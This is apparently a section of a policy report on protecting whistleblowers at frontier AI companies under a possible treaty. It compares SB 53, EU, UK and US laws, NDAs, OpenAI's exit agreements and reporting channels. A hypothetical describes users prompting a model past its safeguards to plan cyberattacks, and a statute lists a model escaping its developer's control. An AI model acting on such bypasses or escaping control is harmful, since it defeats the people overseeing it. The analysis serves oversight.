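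Outside evaluators can learn things that most employees cannot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which allowed it to compare rival companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on material that an engineer who runs a cluster would be unlikely to see in full: five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

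| Source | What it can reveal that an employee may not know | What an employee may know that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Commitments and responsibilities across the whole company | Whether managers follow them |
| The EU code | How a signatory has told the AI Office it manages risk | Work left out of the company's documents |
| Embedded evaluators | Test results, restricted documents and comparisons between companies | Projects outside the agreed scope, and what managers say in private |

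Evaluators are seriously limited in their ability to catch cheating because the company decides what they can see. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company should be selective about what it shares with a reviewer, to reduce the risk of leaks. That is sensible security advice, but it would also let a dishonest company hide the fourth run. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. A treaty could make such access compulsory, though states might resist this further intrusion.

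Evaluators also depend partly on employees. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff may tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, but warn that staff may also censor themselves. An engineer who fears dismissal has good reason to stay quiet in an interview. Evaluators may need protection too. According to the Assembly committee, removing contractors from SB 53's new chapter left outside auditors and red-teamers, who probe models for dangerous behaviour, without its protection. These alternatives therefore work better alongside whistleblower protection than in place of it.

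### What if AI does most of the research?

Automation may leave fewer people who could report a violation. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For monitoring training runs, the success rate was 79%. If an agent rather than the engineer had read the cluster's logs, perhaps nobody would have noticed the missing run.

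Automation could make a report much less likely. If it cut the earlier group from 85 people to 20, each with a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall from 57% to 18%.

OpenAI's figures count tasks, though, not people. A researcher who hands the monitoring to an agent may still read its summary and know that the run took place. Managers, data centre staff and suppliers would also remain. If there were 50 of them alongside the 20 researchers, each might have only a 0.2% chance of reporting, because they understand less of what they see. The chance of at least one report would then be 26%, which is higher than 18% but still less than half the original figure.

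A smaller group also makes it easier for a company to guess who reported. If only five people knew about the fourth run, the company might work out which engineer reported it, even if an anonymous channel hid the engineer's name. Automation therefore makes whistleblowers a less reliable source of information, but it makes legal protection from retaliation more important to those who remain.

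## Which disclosures and which workers are protected

When automation leaves fewer people who could notice a violation, it matters more whether the law protects each of them and which reports it covers. Some whistleblower laws protect only reports of broken rules, while others also protect reports of dangers that no rule forbids. A treaty that sets a minimum standard would have to choose between these approaches and decide how far to extend protection beyond a company's own employees.

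### Why some dangers break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects only reports of violations. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an earlier guide from the Institute for Law & AI, this law is the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies because most of them work in California.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, use a hypothetical case to show what such a law misses. A routine safety test reveals that a user can use prompts to bypass the safeguards on a company's new model and get it to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around and publicly misstates the test results. A creative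 prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee fired before then for warning a government agency would have any legal recourse.

They were writing before SB 53, which bars frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports such a statement. But tens of millions of dollars is far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe, so a false statement about this danger might still not breach the act.

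Legislatures are slow, though in theory they could forbid each new danger as it appears. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, sites with slightly different technology had replaced it, and courts at first found some of those sites lawful.

The argument for protecting only reports of violations is that people can check them against a rule, whereas researchers can honestly disagree about what is dangerous, as trade groups told California's legislators. In a treaty, governments accept specific limits and want to know whether the others keep them. Protecting warnings about other dangers would be a larger commitment, and negotiators would have to agree on what counts as a danger. However, a warning about an unforeseen danger can show governments that they have put the limits in the wrong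 place, and a treaty on a fast-changing technology will need that information.

### How serious the danger must be

SB 53 was California's attempt at a compromise. Its new chapter of the Labor Code protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe all of the following:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.
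- The danger comes from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A single incident would cause all of that harm.
- The model would do it by a listed route. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

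The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that the definition has some odd results. It excludes a danger to 49 people, a model that threatens hundreds of people through separate accidents at different times, and any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. An earlier draft described by LawAI set the threshold at more than 100 people, so the final law is more generous on that point, though on few others.

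California's law protects reports of a danger resulting from a catastrophic *risk*, according to the statutory text on FindLaw, so the harm need not have happened yet. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law generally protects employees only once harm has occurred. This misreading probably comes from the act's list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve actual harm. For example, FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". But that list determines which employees the chapter protects, not what they may report.

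The severity threshold is a more serious obstacle, and the Institute for Law & AI expects it to discourage people from reporting. AI risks are new, and nobody can calculate precisely how much damage they would cause. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for government transparency, told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to show this. That is an exaggeration, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof.

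Other laws set no numerical threshold. New York's standard of a "substantial and specific danger" covers significant harm to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Illinois applies a similar standard to all employees, and federal law applies one to US government staff. Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, the subjects a worker may report include crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, environmental damage, danger to any individual's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these. The worker must also reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest.

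Even the American danger standards would leave out many of the fears that led employees to write the 2024 open letter. Bullock and Arnold expect the words "substantial and specific" to exclude highly speculative harms. An employee whose tests show that a current model can help with cyberattacks could probably meet the standard, but one who fears that a model two generations away will escape human control probably could not.

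### The European list and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, but not reports of a danger that involves no breach. It defines a breach broadly, to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the listed rules as well as unlawful acts. Workers may report breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have. Member states can also protect reports on other subjects. France, for instance, protects reports of a threat to the public interest.

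A list of covered laws has to be updated as new laws pass. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, five years after the directive, and had to add it through Article 87. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the article, a single sentence that applies the directive to reports of infringements of the AI Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and none of the exceptions that legislators added or changed in 2026 affects it.

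Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but for the first year an employee who reported a breach of those duties had no automatic protection. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the European Commission treated confidentiality as the main safeguard during that year, although the directive could already cover some reports that touched on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. The main rules for AI systems that the act classes as high-risk start only in December 2027 or August 2028, so until then companies have few duties to breach for those systems. A treaty could avoid the one-year gap by requiring protection to begin on the same day as companies' duties.

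### Employees, contractors and relatives

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, but only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and nobody yet knows how many people that includes. One type of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security helps to address that risk, and this might include the engineer who maintains the cluster. On a narrow reading, the term covers only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophes. A court may have to decide which reading is correct, but employees have to guess before they report.

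The earlier drafts were much broader. According to San Francisco Public Press, they covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and the governor's expert panel had recommended protecting third parties too. The narrower wording appeared between 2 and 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Its long list of supporters is therefore poor evidence that they accepted the narrower scope. At least two groups that had supported early drafts, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, later criticised the change.

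One argument for the narrow version, noted by the Institute for Law & AI, is that people responsible for handling critical incidents are probably the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. That makes sense for a warning that a model could help build a weapon, which takes expertise to assess, but much less sense for most treaty violations. A technician does not need to understand biology to see that a company has left a building full of chips off its declaration.

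Contractors do a lot of the relevant work. San Francisco Public Press reports that they often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and the Institute for Law & AI says that frontier companies use them for safety testing and even management. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a California court that they are really an employee, but few people would want to risk their income by relying on that argument.

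The EU directive instead protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including self-employed contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, board members, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants. It also protects those who help with a report, as well as colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of it. Protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, both members of a couple there often work in AI, so a company could punish one for what the other reported.

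*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to best practice, recommends a similar list and adds people whom the company wrongly takes for whistleblowers. A company trying to guess who in a small group had reported it might dismiss the wrong person, and a law that protects only those who made a report would not help that person.

The guide also recommends protecting "duty speech", meaning disclosures that are part of a person's normal work. An employer might argue that a safety researcher who told a manager about a dangerous test result was only doing their job and had not blown the whistle. This matters especially for SB 53, which covers only employees with responsibility for risk. California's general law expressly protects disclosures that are part of an employee's duties, but SB 53's new chapter has no such wording.

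### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often test frontier models under a partnership between their organisation and the developer, rather than a paid contract. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how these evaluators might discover that a developer has published only the favourable results, designed a test to understate what the model can do, misrepresented the findings to a regulator, or released the model despite serious warnings. A regulator reading the published report would have no way of knowing this, but the evaluator has seen the original results.

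Laws built around employment protect outside evaluators poorly, because the developer with a motive to retaliate is not their employer. The developer can cut off an evaluator's access to its models or end its partnership with the evaluator's employer. The employer might then dismiss the evaluator to win the developer back. Section 1102.5 could help with the dismissal if the report concerned a violation of law, but not with the lost access. The EU directive covers both kinds of retaliation, since it also protects organisations that the reporter works for and counts cancelling a contract early as retaliation.

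The Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised a similar problem in the United States. Gitau and colleagues cite Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who complained that the Department of Labor's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors. The dismissals suggest that if a treaty protected "employees" and let each state define the word, some authorities would read it narrowly, although the figure does not show how many of the failed cases had merit.

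Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. However, developers mostly grant such access voluntarily, and they might offer less if they feared a lawsuit whenever they ended a partnership. This objection would be much weaker under a treaty that made access compulsory.

### Good faith and reasonable belief

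The laws also differ on when they protect an employee whose report turns out to be wrong. A good-faith standard usually requires only that the employee sincerely believed the report. A reasonable-belief standard also requires, in Ganz and Koch's definition, that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed it in the same circumstances. A cluster engineer would therefore not have to know the treaty's exemptions as well as a lawyer does.

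SB 53 uses both tests. In the text on FindLaw, a covered employee at one of the larger developers may use the company's anonymous channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had reasonable cause. Suppose a safety researcher honestly fears, after one ambiguous test, that a model could help someone make a pathogen. The researcher reports this through the channel, and a manager works out who sent the report and fires them. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, if a court decides that one ambiguous test was not reasonable cause, the researcher has no claim under the chapter, even though they used the channel as the law intended. This mismatch gives people a reason to hold back early and tentative warnings, which are the most useful for preventing harm.

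A treaty could prevent this by requiring states to use the same test for access to a channel and for protection afterwards. Reasonable belief is a better test for a treaty than good faith, although it is stricter in one respect. Article X of the superintelligence draft protects people who report in good faith, which a state could read as requiring pure motives. A company could then defeat an accurate report by showing that the engineer had quarrelled with a manager or hoped to embarrass the firm. Britain dropped good faith as a condition of protection in 2013 and now considers it only when setting compensation. The EU directive treats motive as irrelevant, and Ganz and Koch recommend the same.

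### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal law written for people inside AI companies. Six senators, three from each party, introduced it as S. 1792, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it could apply to a data centre operator or a chip supplier as well as a frontier developer.

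The bill covers reports on two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could allow someone to steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to national security or to people's health or safety. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the required state of mind as good faith, but the bill's wording is "reasonably believes".

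Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase about failing to respond. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure as an appropriate response. They overstate the burden a little, since the bill protects someone who *reasonably believes* that the response was inadequate. But an evaluator or a junior engineer often doesn't know what senior managers have done about a problem, and so may have little basis for any belief about their response.

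Read literally, the phrase also makes a danger reportable only after the company has failed to deal with it. An employee who discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day is giving the company its first chance to respond, so that warning might not qualify. A court might well avoid this perverse result, but the employee cannot count on that.

They also criticize the bill for covering only breaches of federal law, although states have passed most American rules on AI. A researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would still depend on California for protection. This omission would matter for a treaty if the United States left part of the implementation to the states. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who help a coworker report or who refuse to break the law. Without such a clause, an engineer fired for refusing to delete the logs of an undeclared run, before reporting anything,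 might have no claim under the bill.

The bill has moved slowly despite support in both parties. PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it as in a Senate committee in July 2026, fourteen months after its introduction. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

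### Three reports under six laws

Three hypothetical cases show how these rules combine. In each, national law already requires companies to declare their large training runs and AI chips, and the person reporting has good grounds and reports to an authority that the relevant law recognises.

The engineer is the one who found the omitted fourth run. The evaluator is a self-employed contractor testing a model for a developer. The evaluator finds that the model would help a criminal disable a hospital's computers, which could kill ten patients, and the developer decides to release it anyway. No rule forbids the release. The technician works for a separate company that runs a data centre for the developer, and finds racks of chips that the developer has not declared.

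| Law | Engineer, omitted training run | Contract evaluator, danger to ten people | Technician, undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | No: not an employee, and no violation | Yes |
| SB 53's new chapter | No, unless the engineer is a covered employee and the run poses a catastrophic danger | No: not an employee, and the danger is too small | No: the employer is not a frontier developer |
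| New York's general law | Yes | Probably | Only if the technician's own employer also broke the law |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, if the contract makes the evaluator a "worker" | Yes |
| EU directive | Yes, if the duty to declare is in EU law that the directive covers | Only if the release also breaches EU law that the directive covers | Yes, on the same condition as the engineer |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes, if the duty to declare is in federal law | Yes, if the evaluator reasonably believes the response was inadequate | Yes, if the duty to declare is in federal law |

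SB 53's chapter is the only one of the six that a legislature has enacted specifically for frontier AI companies, but it would probably protect none of the three, mainly because it covers breaches of SB 53 and not of other laws. An implementing statute could add the treaty's duties to the chapter, but the technician would still be unprotected unless legislators also extended it to other employers.

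New York protects reports about the employer's own activities, but the technician's evidence concerns a customer. Suppliers, landlords and contractors do much of the work around a large training run, so a treaty should explicitly protect reports about any company the worker came across through their job. The EU directive already does this.

The evaluator would gain little in California from becoming an employee. The danger would still fall outside SB 53, both because it is too small and because a human criminal would be directing the attack. If the model might instead attack the hospital without human direction and put 60 lives at risk, SB 53 would protect an employee with safety duties who reported the danger, but not the contractor who ran the test.

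### How far a treaty would close the gap

If a treaty imposed duties on AI companies, most of these laws would cover the engineer's and the technician's reports. Whether the treaty also helped the evaluator would depend on what those duties were. Violations of a cap on the size of training runs, or of a duty to declare chips, are easy to recognise, but neither rule addresses a dangerous model that complies with the rules. For example, a model trained with a tenth of the permitted computing power might still be able to disable a hospital.

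Broader treaty duties would protect more disclosures. If the treaty required developers to assess serious risks and reduce them before release, the decision to release this model might be a violation, and even California's general law would then protect employees who reported it. SB 53 already partly works this way, because a larger developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law. But a company can limit its exposure by promising very little, and the vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored suggest that many would.

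A broad duty also shifts the argument about danger to whether the company took enough precautions, the difficulty that Gitau and colleagues found in the federal bill. A worker making a report would need reasonable grounds to think that the precautions fell short of a legal standard, and in the first years no court would have explained what that standard meant.

Some evasion would be hard to classify as illegal. Suppose a statute requires a declaration for any run above 10^26 operations, and a company trains one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25, treating them as separate runs. Together they exceed the limit by 20%, but the company's lawyers might argue that neither stage needs a declaration. An engineer who reported this in California would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe it was illegal. Under the directive's wording, it would be enough that the split defeated the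 purpose of the rule. Adding that wording to a treaty would take little effort and would cover the kind of evasion that a well-advised company is most likely to try.

That would still leave dangers that no rule covered. New York's standard is the simplest model for covering them, and it already applies to every industry in the state, so a treaty that adopted it would not require governments to try something new. If governments refused, Ganz and Koch suggest keeping SB 53's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion but dropping its list of routes to harm, so that any cause would count. That would protect an employee who warned that a criminal could use a model to attack a whole hospital network and kill hundreds, but not the evaluator who feared for ten patients.

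## Nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets

An engineer's report can meet every legal condition on what it may cover and still break the NDA the engineer signed. If the law doesn't address contracts, the company can threaten to sue the engineer for breach without firing them.

### How a contract can defeat the law

A company can sue an engineer who discloses its secrets for the resulting losses, which could exceed everything the engineer owns. It may be able to penalize the engineer without going to court, because it often controls the engineer's shares. If the shares are worth $1.7 million and the engineer thinks reporting carries a 5% chance of losing them for good, the expected cost of reporting is $85,000, and the engineer receives no money for reporting to offset it.

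Many American employment contracts also require disputes to go to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides the case in private. The engineer could still win, but colleagues might never learn that the company had retaliated, and the decision would set no precedent for the next employee.

An NDA can keep employees quiet even if no court would enforce it. US courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce NDAs against whistleblowers, but LawAI points out that an employee cannot be sure in advance what a particular court will do. Companies may choose very broad wording out of caution, even if they don't want to silence anyone.

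### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI put most of these pressures on its departing staff. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising it for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned.

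*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, quotes some of the clauses. A breach would make the former employee liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The post estimates from an incomplete list of former staff, not a count of signatures, that more than 500 people may have signed. A letter in the termination papers gave staff 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity.

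Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts it at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo later signed the 2024 open letter.

OpenAI reversed course within days of the Vox report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents from April 2023 that gave the company sweeping powers over staff equity. According to Business Insider, they were incorporation papers for the holding company that handles the equity, and Altman had signed them. His signature does not prove that he had read the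 passages granting those powers.

The company emailed former employees to release them from non-disparagement agreements, but the emails left some unsure what they could say. One person commented under the LessWrong post that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning that it had existed, so they had to ask the company for permission to mention it. Another, who had moved to METR, questioned whether the email was legally binding, because the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. This person also thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements held back safety criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did, because they cover anything an employee saw inside the company. A treaty that banned only non-disparagement agreements would therefore leave the larger obstacle in place.

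In July 2024 a letter to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public. In it, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
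- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep agreements confidential even where the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The lawyer wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for every improper agreement. OpenAI had already promised changes, but the letter (available on Law360) cites a 2015 case to show that the SEC can still penalize a company that corrects its agreements late. In that case, the SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR over an old confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to rewrite it and inform its employees.

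Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 asking for the revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation. OpenAI replied that its policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. OpenAI had not yet supplied the documents the senator's staff had requested in July, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). No SEC penalty or settlement over the agreements appears to have become public since. The SEC seldom discloses its investigations, so this does not show that it rejected the complaint.

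A newer dispute at OpenAI is about confidential information rather than criticism. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. In a letter described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak, who was told he was fired for talking to METR, said that doing so had been part of his job. OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked the company to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and why it was a firing offence.

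The public does not know what they shared, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Either way, the law would probably not have protected them. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knows of no law that covers disclosures to outside safety groups and thinks there probably should not be one.

### What existing laws override

The table compares five rules that legislators have written for such contracts. One is the section that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025).

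| Rule | What it overrides | What the company can still enforce |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Secrecy towards the press and outside groups; arbitration clauses |
| EU directive, Articles 21 and 24 | Any agreement that waives or limits the directive's rights, including an arbitration agreement made before the dispute; liability for a report that the worker reasonably thought necessary to reveal a breach | Secrecy about anything not needed to reveal a breach; liability for a separate crime, such as hacking, committed to get the information |
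| UK Employment Rights Act, section 43J | Any term in an agreement between worker and employer, including a settlement, that would stop a protected disclosure | The rest of the agreement |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any action that impedes a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including a threat to enforce an NDA | Secrecy on other subjects and towards other agencies |
| US trade secret immunity, 18 USC 1833(b) | Liability under trade secret law for telling a government official or a lawyer, in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Trade secret claims over disclosures to the press or about lawful dangers; possibly claims for breach of contract |

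SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts protects only covered employees, and the engineer may not be one. Section 1102.5, the general law the engineer would rely on, bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting but does not mention contracts. LawAI criticised the same wording in an early draft of SB 53 because it probably would not cover an individual NDA outside a wider company policy. Legislators then added the word "contract" to SB 53 but did not change the general law. A standard form that every employee signs might count as a policy, but a settlement negotiated with one person probably would not.

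Equity agreements may fall outside both laws. Section 43J covers agreements between a worker and "his employer", and SB 53 binds the frontier developer. If a separate holding company controls the shares, as at OpenAI, its lawyers could argue that neither law covers its agreement with the engineer. A court might reject that argument, but a treaty could remove the doubt by copying the SEC rule, which applies to any person who impedes a report.

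Congress would also have to amend the trade secret immunity in two ways to make it work with a treaty. The immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so an American engineer who reported to the treaty body might not be protected. And because the immunity applies to liability under trade secret law, a company could argue that it may still sue for breach of the NDA.

Restricting arbitration agreements also requires national legislation, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single them out. California therefore could not easily have banned them in SB 53. Congress can ban them, and Sayidali and colleagues note that the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar arbitration agreements signed before a dispute arises.

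### When the contract is under another country's law

Suppose the engineer works in London for a Californian developer, the NDA specifies California law and courts, and the engineer reports the missing run to a British regulator. A British court could still treat the NDA as void for that report, because section 204 of the Employment Rights Act makes it irrelevant which country's law governs the employment. EU courts would reach a similar result under the Rome I Regulation, which lets an employer and employee choose a governing law but preserves the mandatory protections of the country where the employee usually works.

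The company could sue in California instead. The court there would probably apply California law, as the contract provides. SB 53 does not protect a report to a British regulator, so the company might win. Even if British courts refused to enforce the judgment, the company could try to collect from the engineer's shares in the United States.

Now suppose the engineer works in San Francisco under an NDA with a clause selecting English law, and reports to California's Attorney General. Section 43J voids the NDA only for disclosures that the British Act protects, and California's Attorney General is not one of the authorities designated to receive reports under that Act. The engineer would do better to rely on section 925 of California's Labor Code, which generally lets people who live and work in the state reject a contract term that would deprive them of the protection of California law in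 a dispute arising there, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate the term.

Article X of the superintelligence draft would void terms that limit protected disclosures. To work in both of these cases, a treaty clause would have to settle whose definition of a protected disclosure counts and bind the courts of both countries. It could read:

> A contract term is void to the extent that it prevents, penalises or requires consent for a report that meets this treaty's minimum standard and is made to the competent authority of any member state. This applies whatever law the contract specifies, wherever the parties signed it, and whether the other party is the employer or a connected company. No court of a member state shall enforce such a term, or any foreign judgment or arbitral award based on it.

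The California court would then have to accept the London report as protected. The wording refers to the treaty's minimum standard because governments would be unlikely to agree to void contracts whenever another member chose to protect a disclosure. If France went beyond that minimum and protected reports to newspapers, California could still enforce an NDA against an employee who made such a report.

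The clause would be compatible with existing arbitration law. The 1958 New York Convention obliges states to enforce foreign arbitral awards but lets them refuse when an award conflicts with their public policy. A company could still sue in a country outside the AI treaty and seize whatever the engineer owned there.

### Protecting real secrets

A law that cancelled every duty of secrecy would do harm. LawAI warns that if such a law protected all disclosures about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and research methods by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

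The obvious safeguard is to protect only what is needed to show the violation, which for the missing run is a few log entries. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the logs show that 40,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed, the total is

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

That exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The engineer has shown that the company should have declared the run, and has not revealed what the model can do or how the researchers trained it.

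Employees will not always judge correctly which documents a report needs, especially if they copy files in a hurry. If they lost all protection for disclosing one unnecessary page, the company's lawyers would search for such a page. The EU directive reduces this danger by requiring only that the worker had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure necessary. A treaty could also let the company claim for harm caused by the unnecessary material but forbid it to punish the employee for reporting.

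A ban on handing over model weights would do little harm, because an authority with inspection powers can examine them at the company. If the engineer fears that managers will delete or swap the file, he or she could give the authority a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly be different if the file were changed. The authority could later use the hash to check that it had the right model, but nobody could rebuild the model from it.

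Code is harder to exclude from what employees may disclose, because sometimes the code itself is the violation. A ten-line script that removes certain training runs from the company's declaration may be the best evidence that the omission was deliberate. The treaty should therefore bar employees from transferring whole codebases and working training systems but allow them to share short extracts.

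These limits protect a secret only if the recipient keeps it. The US trade secret immunity requires a disclosure to be "in confidence", which binds the employee but does not make the official's computer secure. Implementing statutes would need to restrict who may open a report and penalise officials who leak it. They should also keep the employee protected if an official leaks the report, since the company might otherwise sue the employee over a disclosure that someone else made.

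## Where employees can report, and what happens when their government is involved

Who receives a report affects whether the violation is corrected and the employee is protected, as well as whether the report stays secret. The engineer who found the missing training run could take the logs to the company, to a national authority or, if the treaty provided for it, to the treaty body. The company can correct an honest mistake fastest, but it also has the most to hide. A national authority can force the company to open its records, unless the government itself is behind the violation. The treaty body is independent of both, but it has little power to protect someone who lives under the government they have reported.

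An employee who reports to the wrong recipient can lose all protection. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticises US law for this. For example, Paul Somers, a vice president, lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, did not cover him because he had not gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A treaty could prevent this by requiring states to protect the same report whether an employee takes it to a manager or a regulator.

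### The company's own channel

Under SB 53, a company must send anyone who reports through its anonymous channel a monthly update on the status of the investigation and any action it has taken, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. At least once a quarter, the company must also share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a problem.

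SB 53 requires only that the process be "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could hand it to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act also sets no deadline for investigations, so the company could tell the engineer every month for a year that the review is continuing.

The EU directive covers far more employers, since any company with at least 50 workers needs an internal channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and name an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the worker what it has done or plans to do, and why, even if it hasn't finished following up. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

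An internal report is often a sensible first step. If the company's lawyers had a good reason to exempt the fourth run, they could explain it quickly, and no regulator would need to see the logs. But if managers left the run out on purpose, an internal report gives them time to delete the evidence and look for the person who found it. The engineer usually can't tell which of these happened, and that is a good reason not to make internal reporting compulsory.

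### National authorities

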